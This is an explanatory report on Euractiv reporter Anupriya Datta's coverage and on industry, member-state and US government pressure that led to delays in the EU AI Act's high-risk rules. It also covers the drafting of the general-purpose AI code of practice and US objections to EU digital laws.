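# Anupriya Datta's reporting on industry and US pressure over the EU AI Act

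## Anupriya Datta, Euractiv and the rules at issue

Anupriya Datta is a technology reporter at Euractiv, a Brussels-based news site that covers European Union policy. She joined in January 2025, five months after the EU's law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), came into force. While the EU was phasing in the law, US AI companies, European industry and the US government pressed for the rules to be softened or delayed. Copyright owners wanted stricter rules on the use of their work to train AI models.

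Before joining Euractiv, Datta was a technology adviser in the European Parliament. *Anupriya Datta*, a short biography from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, also lists a master's degree in law from Maastricht University and names online platforms and competition as Datta's subjects. In practice, those subjects mainly involve two laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and products online and the duties of the platforms that carry them. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest digital companies. Both are separate from the AI Act, but many of the same firms have to comply with all three, and a complaint from Washington about "EU tech rules" can refer to any of them.

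Christophe Leclercq founded Euractiv in 1999. On its standards page, Euractiv describes itself as a pan-European network that covers EU policy "upstream of decisions", while officials and politicians are still arguing over the text. Technology is one of its eight subject areas. Its coverage mostly suits officials, parliamentary staff, lobbyists, lawyers and campaigners with a professional stake in the outcome, some of whom are also its sources. A trade association that wants the Commission to change its mind has good reason to show its letter to a Brussels reporter.

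### How the reporting works

Datta works from leaked drafts, interviews, letters and press answers from spokespeople for the European Commission, the EU's executive. These sources are common in Brussels journalism, but some are more reliable than others. Stories by Datta's colleagues on the AI Act show the differences. Summaries of those stories appear in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter*, a listing for a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

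In early 2026 Maximilian Henning of Euractiv reported that a second compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, set out wider inspection powers for the Commission's AI Office. The draft was good evidence of what governments were considering in February, but much weaker evidence of what they would finally agree, because the text could still change.

Letters are easier to check because they have a date and signatories. Eliza Gkritsi, also of Euractiv, reported on a letter dated 8 August 2024 in which eleven technology industry associations complained about a six-week consultation in the middle of summer and asked for at least two more weeks. The Commission moved the deadline to 18 September. This case is unusual because the demand, the response and the result are all on record.

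Officials can go further in interviews than their institution's official line. Claudie Moreau reported in early 2025 that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, had confirmed that the AI Act would be part of a coming package on digital rules. Sioli indicated to Euractiv that the exercise would probably look at overlaps with other laws. It remained unclear whether it meant reopening the Act itself. Datta's interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, relates to the dispute with Washington.

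Two of Datta's stories appeared alongside quick, guarded answers from spokespeople, and other outlets' reports give context for them. On 28 August 2025, when one of the stories was published, a Commission spokesperson promised that Virkkunen would "fight back" against unfounded claims about EU technology law, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in *EU tech chief to 'fight back' against Trump's allegations, Commission says*. Lawmakers had criticised Virkkunen's absence from the argument over recent US threats.

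The other story, of 23 October 2025, concerned ChatGPT and the DSA. The law's strictest rules apply to what it calls very large online platforms and very large online search engines. OpenAI had just disclosed that ChatGPT had more than 120 million monthly users in Europe, and on 22 October, according to Kroet (2025), a Commission spokesperson hinted that the chatbot could fall under those rules. Ten months later, on 31 August 2026, the Commission said it would classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

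The ChatGPT case also shows how AI became part of Datta's reporting on platforms. OpenAI's models fall under the AI Act, and ChatGPT, the service that offers them to the public, now falls under the DSA as well, on the reasoning that people use it to search. The DSA's definition of a search engine, which Pinsent Masons quote, covers services that let users search, in principle, all websites with a query "in the form of a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input". A chatbot that searches the web fits this definition fairly well, even though lawmakers wrote it with older products in mind.

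### Which stories are Datta's

Readers can trace only a small part of Euractiv's AI Act coverage to Datta. The two dated stories above, of 28 August and 23 October 2025, are securely attributed to her, but the second is about a different law. The summaries at MyPodcastData credit Euractiv stories on the AI Act to Henning, Gkritsi, Moreau, Jacob Wulff Wold and Théophane Hartmann. These summaries reproduce only the opening of each newsletter, so the absence of Datta's name is weak evidence that she didn't cover the Act. The credits do show that several Euractiv reporters covered it, so an AI Act story from Euractiv can't be assumed to be Datta's.

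In July 2025 a group of organisations published 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). A footnote cites a Euractiv story of 4 June 2025 headlined "Polish Council Presidency suggests to 'stop-the-clock' on AI Act implementation". The story is relevant to this report, but the footnote doesn't name a reporter, so it isn't enough to credit the story to anyone.

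Shared bylines raise a smaller problem. Both reporters are responsible for the story, but readers can't tell from the byline which of them obtained a document or made a call. Gkritsi and Hartmann, for instance, reported together in July 2024 on the European Parliament's plan for a group to monitor the law's implementation.

News reports are also poor evidence of what a reporter thinks. Euractiv says it aims to summarise issues "without taking sides", and a reporter can relay an industry demand for a pause, or the objections to it, without agreeing. Datta's news stories are therefore no basis for saying what Datta thinks about the dangers of AI or how strictly the EU should regulate it.

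### What the AI Act requires, and when

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and Council agreed on it in December 2023, the Council approved it on 21 May 2024, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. Duties under the law grow with risk. A spam filter carries none, while a chatbot has to make clear to its users that they are dealing with a machine. The law bans a few uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Most of the later argument concerned two other groups of rules.

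One covers high-risk systems. These are AI systems that serve as safety components of products already under EU safety law, such as lifts or toys, and systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights in situations the Act lists, such as hiring. Their providers must keep technical documentation and run a quality management system, and public bodies that use them must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Companies also need technical standards, which turn the law's general wording into specifications engineers can test against. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still writing those standards in late 2025.

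The other group covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. According to MyPodcastData, the Commission's working test is whether a model can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train. Providers must draw up technical documentation and keep it current. Linklaters' *EU AI Act General Purpose AI model rules now apply* explains that they must also disclose information about their training data and compliance with EU copyright law. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold, the provider must notify the Commission and meet stricter safety and security requirements, because the law treats models of that size as a possible risk to the EU as a whole.

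The rules cover the model as well as the finished product because a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot examine how that model was made. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* describes the model developer's "particular responsibility" to give regulators and such companies a good understanding of what the model can do.

The original timetable ran over three years.

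| Original date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses; duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties on high-risk systems in the listed areas; the AI Office's enforcement powers over new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems inside regulated products; duties and enforcement for GPAI models already on the market before August 2025 |

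The first two dates did not change, but the high-risk dates moved to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported the deal to move them in May 2026, and the Council gave its final approval in June.

Enforcement is split between the AI Office, a department of the Commission that oversees GPAI models, and national authorities, which were mainly responsible for high-risk systems. The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel, planned to have 60 independent experts, which may alert it to emerging risks. Every member state had to name its national authorities by 2 August 2025, but Poland, for one, missed that date. The AI Office has also had critics. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted complaints about the pace and resources of enforcement.

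As the table shows, GPAI providers had legal duties from August 2025, but the European Commission explained that the AI Office could enforce them only a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. During that first year without enforcement, the main sign of whether a provider took its duties seriously was how it responded to the voluntary code of practice.

### The code of practice

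The Act sets out what GPAI providers must achieve but leaves open much of the method, which the code fills in. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a way to ease compliance while outside bodies develop the technical standards.

Who would write the code of practice was contentious from the start. In July 2024, seven members of the European Parliament from across the political range wrote to the AI Office. They were concerned that the Commission planned to begin with the model providers alone, which could let the companies define the practices by which the EU would judge them. The process that followed was much wider. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024. The consultation received almost 430 submissions and revealed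 the main division early, with providers and other participants disagreeing about how much providers should disclose about their data and how they should assess risk.

The experts presented their first draft on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Participants sent 354 written comments on it. A second draft was out by early January 2025. The third should have appeared in the week of 17 February but came out on 11 March, and the final text was then due on 2 May (Agence Europe, *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

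The code came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), credits 13 independent experts and more than 1,000 stakeholders, while Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) puts the number of stakeholders at nearly 1,000. Providers had 23 days between the final text and the start of their legal duties. The code's delay also gave an argument to those who wanted more time. Mondaq's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* reports that during the Polish presidency of the Council in the first half of 2025, one idea under discussion was to postpone the Act's dates if tools such as the code were not ready.

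The final version has three chapters and 40 measures, by the count of the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The transparency and copyright chapters are for every GPAI provider, while the safety and security chapter is for providers of the most powerful models. Much of the detail is administrative. The transparency chapter, for instance, comes with a standard form for documenting a model. Freshfields' *The final General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists among the late changes a 14-day period for answering downstream companies' requests for additional information, and firmer wording on trade secrets.

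Providers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet their duties under the Act either way. Much of the public argument about the code blurred that distinction. A provider that signs and follows the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, and European Commission officials promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways. A provider that does not sign has to meet the same duties by its own means and explain to the AI Office why those means are enough. For a company with a large legal department, this may not cost very much.

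A signature could carry that weight only after member states and the Commission had judged the code adequate. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reported that the AI Board, where national governments sit, and the Commission both approved it in the last days before 2 August 2025. The Commission also promised separate guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. Those guidelines do not bind the courts, but companies can use them to see how the Commission intends to interpret the law.

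## How companies pressed to weaken or delay the rules

Neither of the two stories confirmed as Datta's is about company lobbying over the AI Act. A Euractiv story of 4 June 2025, whose author is unconfirmed, covered the Polish presidency's proposal to "stop the clock". Bertuzzi (2025), in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*, had described the proposal for the regulatory news service MLex a day earlier. The companies' own letters and other outlets' reports are better sources on the lobbying.

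Those sources describe two campaigns. US AI companies lobbied mainly over the wording of the code of practice, while a group of large European companies asked for more time.

### US companies and the code

The companies' main complaint was that the code would demand more than the Act does. Meta was the bluntest, with Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objecting to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. Google's objections were narrower. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned in July 2025 that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. The drafters had already partly addressed the trade secrets concern with firmer wording in the final text.

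*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an early 2025 lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, makes a similar case. It warns of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" that would slow the adoption of AI tools in Europe. It also describes the drafting groups as led by members of civil society, though campaigners saw the process differently.

The third draft, of March 2025, was softer on risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen to complain that assessing and reducing various such risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had worked on the Act feared the Commission was giving way to US technology companies and the Trump administration.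 The change was visible in the draft, but the lawmakers were inferring that lobbying had caused it.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl tried to fill that gap with a joint study, published on 30 April 2025. Both groups campaign for tighter limits on corporate influence. They conducted interviews, analysed lobbying papers and concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. Kroet (2025) summarised the findings for Euronews in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

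The study found that model providers were invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen US technology companies took part, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Civil society organisations, publishers and smaller companies attended other workshops, where the study found they could do little more than vote with emojis for questions and comments on Slido, an online polling tool.

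Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. The answer Euronews quoted did not address the dedicated workshops. There is a fair argument for holding them, since model providers have to carry out the code's measures and know things about testing large models that the drafters needed to hear. But that is a reason to give providers more access than other participants, and the Commission said access had been equal.

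The study gives stronger evidence of access than of influence. Interviews and lobbying papers can show who took part in discussions and what they asked for. To show that a request changed the text, a researcher would also need to know why the chairs accepted it, because the chairs may have had their own legal reasons.

The complaint came up again near the end of the drafting. In a 30 June opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage.

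The final code came out on 10 July. OpenAI said within days that it would sign, while Google and Anthropic had not yet taken a position, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Microsoft would probably sign. Meta refused on 18 July. According to Kroet (2025) in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kaplan said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty for developers. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral eventually signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

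Most of the companies that had attended the workshops signed the code. A critic could take this as a sign that they had already got much of what they wanted, but they would also have signed if it was simply the easiest way to show compliance. The signatures alone don't show which explanation is right. Outside industry, Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argued that the code would be valuable for the global governance of AI.

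### The letter of 3 July 2025

When Meta defended its refusal, it said it shared the concerns of European businesses. Two weeks earlier, some of the largest had asked the Commission to pause the Act.

In June, CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, had already called for a pause because critical parts of the framework were missing only weeks before the GPAI rules were to apply, Reuters reported. On 30 June, Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) revealed a separate letter in which dozens of start-ups and investors, including the AI video company Synthesia and the coding company Lovable, warned that start-ups might leave Europe.

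The letter of 3 July carried more weight because European companies signed it. Until then, most of the lobbying against the Act had come from large US technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The companies asking for a delay now included Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy, BNP Paribas, TotalEnergies and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Mistral also signed the letter, a few weeks before it signed the code.

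The organiser was the EU AI Champions Initiative. The American investment firm General Catalyst had launched it in February 2025 with more than 60 European companies, according to HLTH's *General Catalyst Launches EU AI Champions Initiative* (2025). The text on the initiative's website is addressed to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné, and Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis.

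The signatories wanted a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect, covering the GPAI duties due the following month and the high-risk duties due in August 2026. Their letter, quoted at length in RCR Wireless News' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*, praises the EU's "careful balance between regulation and innovation" and does not attack the law's principles. It complains that the rules are unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex at a time when European companies have to compete globally. The signatories also noted that the code of practice had still not appeared. During the pause, they wanted a workable plan for applying the law and further simplification of the law itself, so they were seeking changes to the law as well as more time to prepare.

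Outlets reported different numbers of signatories. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), citing the Financial Times, counted the chief executives of 44 companies. *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?*, an explainer published at the time, gave 45 companies, and The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) gave 46 executives. Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act* counted 49 business leaders.

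RCR Wireless News printed a list of 50 names. One is the organiser and three are associations: the European AI Forum, the German AI Association and the German Startup Association. Leaving out the organiser gives 49, and leaving out the associations as well gives 46. The two lowest figures may come from an earlier version of the list. These differences explain why a reader may find four numbers for the same letter, but they do not affect the argument.

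### The case against a delay

A group of associations replied on 9 July in an open letter to Virkkunen, Séjourné and Dombrovskis. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reports 43 signatories, including the digital rights network EDRi and the European consumer organisation BEUC. They objected to "growing pressure" for a pause and asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act.

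They argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. In the passage Kroet quoted, they also said simplification should build on "hard-won legal protections" instead of dismantling them. The point about evidence was a good one against the broader claims in the companies' letter. "Europe's AI ambitions" is too vague to measure, and in July 2025 the duties in question had not yet begun, so nobody could have observed what they cost. The point was less effective against the narrower complaint that the standards and guidance were late, because they were.

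Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, thought a delay was acceptable but worried that the law would lose momentum if the delay was long, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory later warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some companies might rush risky systems onto the market before the new deadline to avoid the cost of compliance. This could work because a high-risk system already on the market when the Act's duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A 16-month postponement can therefore exempt some systems for much longer, although public authorities that use such systems face a separate deadline.

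### From refusal to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission initially refused to delay the rules. Regnier said on 4 July that there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, a statement Uuk repeated in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. The law firm King & Spalding told clients that the request had failed and that the GPAI duties would begin on 2 August as planned.

Other statements were less final. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was not offering a "generalised" grace period "at this stage". According to IAPP, a second spokesperson told Euractiv that all options remained open. In June, Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation* had reported that Virkkunen declined to rule out postponing parts of the Act. She had also promised a decision by the end of August if standards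 and guidelines were not ready. Bertuzzi's *Decision to pause EU AI Act may come at next AI Board* (2025) reported on the day of Regnier's refusal that the EU might decide on 18 September whether to delay parts of the law. Czechia, Denmark and Germany were among the governments that wanted a delay.

Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Latvia opposed pausing the rules for high-risk AI systems, although more countries favoured a pause, according to MLex's *EU countries divided over potential AI Act pause*. Denmark, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2025, kept pushing for one. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said on 10 October that companies lacked the guidelines and standards they needed to comply. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" she asked, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

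On 19 November the Commission proposed the delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. In their Reuters article *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*, Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported that the package was meant to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive. The Commission insisted that simplification was not deregulation.

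Under the Commission's proposal, high-risk duties would begin a set number of months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates. Their talks with the Commission first failed in the spring of 2026, then succeeded in May. The Council gave its final approval in late June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported, about five weeks before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

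The table sets the result beside the request. The third column adds two years to each original date.

| Duties | Original date | With a two-year pause | Date in the final law | Delay granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of new GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| AI Office enforcement for new GPAI models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2026 | None |
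| GPAI models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2027 | None |
| High-risk systems in the listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The companies got two-thirds of the delay they wanted for the listed high-risk systems, half of it for high-risk systems inside regulated products, and none for GPAI models. This was partly because there was little time left to delay the GPAI rules. The letter appeared 30 days before the first GPAI duties began, and the Commission could not change the date without the approval of both Parliament and Council, which spent more than seven months on the omnibus.

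Legislators chose not to postpone the AI Office's enforcement powers, though they had time to do so before the powers were due in August 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, written after the May deal, the Office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations of a model and require a provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for failing to comply with its requests for information or evaluation. The Office said it would continue to rely first on technical discussions with providers and use its formal powers where those discussions proved insufficient.

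The omnibus also gave national authorities another year, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI systems under supervision. It simplified some duties for smaller organisations. It made the law stricter in one area, widening restrictions on AI used to create non-consensual intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

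### Lobbying and late standards

The official explanation for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and they were. In the autumn of 2025, less than a year before the first high-risk deadline, CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up their work. Poland had already proposed postponing the rules where standards were not yet available, in a note in early June, a month before the companies' chief executives sent their letter.

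Late standards also explain the pattern in the table well. The high-risk duties depended on those standards and were postponed. GPAI providers had the code of practice by July 2025, and their dates did not change. If company pressure alone had decided the outcome, GPAI models would probably have received some relief too, since the US companies with the largest lobbying operations make them and European companies asked for it in their letter.

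But the EU could have kept its original deadlines even though the standards were late. Companies may comply with the Act without using standards, though this is harder and riskier. The Act also allows the Commission to write its own common specifications when standards are missing or inadequate. Choosing a delay over these alternatives was a political decision, which the Commission made while promising business a lighter regulatory burden. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) lists competitiveness and the burden of regulation first among its reasons. The switch to fixed dates further weakened the link between the delay and the standards, because companies now keep the whole delay even if the standards arrive early.

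Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put more weight on lobbying. In a later analysis they found that 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations, and concluded that the omnibus packages came from corporate "wish-lists". The imbalance is large, but a count of meetings does not show what anyone gained from them. Verdict (2025) cites the same groups' estimate of €151 million in technology lobbying in Brussels, which does not separate lobbying on the AI Act from lobbying on other issues.

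The letter of 3 July probably changed little. Before it appeared, Poland had already raised a delay with ministers and Virkkunen had declined to rule one out. The letter also asked for a full two years and relief for GPAI models, but the EU granted neither. The longer campaign for lighter regulation probably mattered more, because it made a delay look like the natural response when the standards fell behind schedule. By then, part of that pressure was coming from Washington.

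## How the US government objected to EU technology law

The US government objected to several EU laws, and the AI Act was seldom its main target. Before the EU and the US reached a trade deal in July 2025, the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, thought President Trump wanted Europe to get rid of the DMA and digital services taxes, and to weaken the DSA and the AI Act. Digital services taxes are national taxes on large technology companies' revenue, so the Commission can't repeal them.

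| Target | Main US objection | Main forms of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and code of practice | Cost to innovation; duties beyond the law | Speeches and a diplomatic letter |
| DSA | Censorship; cost to US platforms | Diplomatic lobbying, a hearing, warnings to US companies |
| DMA | Discrimination against US companies | Tariffs and the threat of a trade investigation |
| National digital services taxes | Revenue taken from US companies | Tariff threats and trade investigations |

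Most of Datta's traceable stories on the dispute concern the DSA and the DMA.

### The objections to the AI Act

Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also complained about the burden of EU digital laws on American companies, but did not ask for any particular change to the AI Act. Datta, who had joined Euractiv the month before, is not known to have covered the speech.

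The US Mission to the EU, which represents the American government in Brussels, was more specific. In April it wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the third draft of the code of practice. According to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025), the Mission said that the EU shouldn't adopt the code in its current form. Politico obtained the letter, and *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) reported that the Mission objected that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" and wanted improvements "to better enable AI innovation".

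The evidence for the Mission's largest request is weaker. An unnamed person familiar with the letter said the Mission had asked the EU to pause the entire rollout of the AI Act until it addressed the American concerns, according to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). The pause would have affected high-risk systems as well as GPAI models. The request came more than two months before European chief executives asked for a two-year pause.

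The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that the Commission would not back down on the code, although publication might be delayed. The code then missed its 2 May deadline. US pressure may have contributed, but the drafting was already behind schedule in March, before the letter became public. CCIA Europe blamed the delay on proposals that went beyond the Act.

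US companies might also have abandoned the code because their government opposed it. In May an EU official told Euronews that the companies remained "very proactive" and did not seem to be pulling back because of the new administration, Kroet reported. Most of the large ones signed. The GPAI duties also began on time, so the EU rejected the request for a general halt. It is much harder to tell whether the letter changed any wording, because the Mission repeated complaints that US companies had already made, and a softer measure would have satisfied both.

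Datta isn't known to have covered the letter either. The credit for that reporting belongs to MLex, Bloomberg and Politico.

### The dispute Datta followed

Datta's reporting on the wider dispute runs from August to October 2025. It covers the trade deal, a warning from a US regulator, a congressional hearing and an interview with Virkkunen. Much of the detail comes from other outlets.

The Commission had promised that it would "not make any concessions on its digital and technology rules" in the trade talks. Kroet reported in July that Peter Navarro, a senior Trump adviser, had accused the EU of using the DMA and DSA for "lawfare" against American technology companies. In August, Datta reported the Commission's assurances that the trade deal did not change the digital laws.

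The text of the deal mostly supports the Commission. The joint statement, published in August, contains no demand for changes to the DSA or DMA, according to the news site PYMNTS. But both sides promised "to address unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission could accept this wording because it denied that its laws were trade barriers. The US government thought they were, so the two sides could interpret the promise differently.

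In the same week, on 21 August, Andrew Ferguson sent 13 technology companies a letter warning them about foreign laws on online content and encryption. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. Datta covered the letter. Its recipients included Apple and Alphabet, according to Reuters' *FTC Chair warns tech firms not to weaken data privacy* (2025).

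Ferguson could not change the DSA, but he could make some ways of complying with it riskier for American companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Ferguson argued that a company might break this law if it censored Americans or weakened their encryption to satisfy a foreign government, as *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon et al., 2025) explained to clients of the law firm Skadden. Many platforms prefer one set of rules for all their users because it is cheaper to run, but the warning gave them a reason to apply their European rules only in Europe.

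European lawyers thought Ferguson had misread the DSA. Tim Van Canneyt of the law firm Fieldfisher said the DSA's limits apply only to content that is illegal in the EU, according to *FTC Chair’s DSA Warning Draws Pushback from Brussels and London Partners*. This is a good answer to the claim that the DSA orders platforms to censor Americans, but it doesn't fully address Ferguson's concern, because a company might still apply a European policy worldwide for convenience.

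Trump went further a few days later, threatening tariffs on countries whose technology rules affected American companies. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU tech chief faces pressure to confront Trump over digital threats* that the threat led to calls for Virkkunen to respond firmly.

In early September, the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on European rules and American speech. Its chairman, Jim Jordan, had already sent EU leaders several letters arguing that their policies restricted Americans' freedom of expression. The committee can call witnesses, collect documents from US companies and publish its findings, but it can't amend EU law or compel a European commissioner to appear. A hearing therefore works mainly by generating publicity and building support in Washington for measures the administration could take.

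Virkkunen replied in a letter on 1 September, according to Datta's coverage. She defended the EU's digital laws as a protection for fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. "I will keep enforcing them, for our kids, citizens and businesses," she wrote, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Virkkunen Says EU Digital Laws Protect Rights* (2025).

In October Virkkunen told Datta in an interview that she saw no need to be "provocative". The remark helps explain why she was less combative than some lawmakers had wanted. She had promised in September to enforce the law, so the interview is better evidence of her tone than of a retreat from enforcement. She took the same line in January 2026, saying that differences over digital rules should not become a source of confrontation (Grobe, 2026, *EU Commissioner Virkkunen urges US to respect EU digital rules*).

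In August 2025 Reuters reported that the State Department had told American diplomats in Europe to lobby governments against the DSA. In November US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked digital rules to steel tariffs. Euractiv covered both episodes, but the bylines are unconfirmed, so the stories can't be credited to Datta.

### Tariffs and fees

Lutnick came to Brussels less than a week after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. The US had imposed 50 per cent tariffs on European steel and aluminium in June, and the EU badly wanted them reduced. Kroet reported that Lutnick said the EU should find a "balanced approach" to its digital rules and that the US would then "handle the steel and aluminium issues". Virkkunen responded by stressing the importance of the DMA and DSA.

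The US can apply this kind of pressure just by keeping an existing tariff in place. European steelmakers, who have no stake in the DMA, then have a reason to want a compromise on it.

One legal basis for new tariffs is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) impose trade restrictions if it investigates a foreign government's conduct and finds that it is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. Trump told USTR to scrutinise the DMA and DSA in February 2025, and a finding of discrimination would give it wide discretion over the response, according to Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*.

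Section 301 covers services as well as goods. In December 2025 USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued what USTR called discrimination against American companies. It named Spotify, SAP, DHL and Mistral, which makes GPAI models. Fees on services could hurt European companies that a tariff on steel or cars would not affect. They would also punish companies that had no part in writing the rules, including Mistral, which had signed the letter asking for a pause in the AI Act.

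### The arguments on each side

The US complaint about discrimination is partly about which companies pay fines. EUISS, the EU's foreign policy research institute, noted that the White House has described US technology companies as victims of "overseas extortion and unfair fines and penalties". Virkkunen responded in April 2025 that the rules "are not trade barriers" and apply equally to European, American and Chinese companies, according to Brussels Signal's *‘EC will enforce digital laws against US tech companies,’ says Commissioner Virkkunen* (2025). She added that larger companies face higher requirements.

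The laws apply based on company size, not nationality, but most of the companies above the size thresholds are American. Whether this counts as discrimination depends on whether the thresholds reflect the risks the laws are meant to address. The AI Act's thresholds have a plausible basis, since its strictest duties apply to the models that took the most computing power to train, wherever the developer is based.

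The objection most directly relevant to the AI Act is its cost. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argued that the Act falls disproportionately on American companies because they are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU, and that compliance costs and possible fines could deter investment and weaken the US in its competition with China. Nagrath was writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and not for the US government, but the argument closely resembles what US officials have said. Compliance does cost money, but the claim about competition with China is weaker, because Chinese providers must follow the same rules when they sell in the EU.

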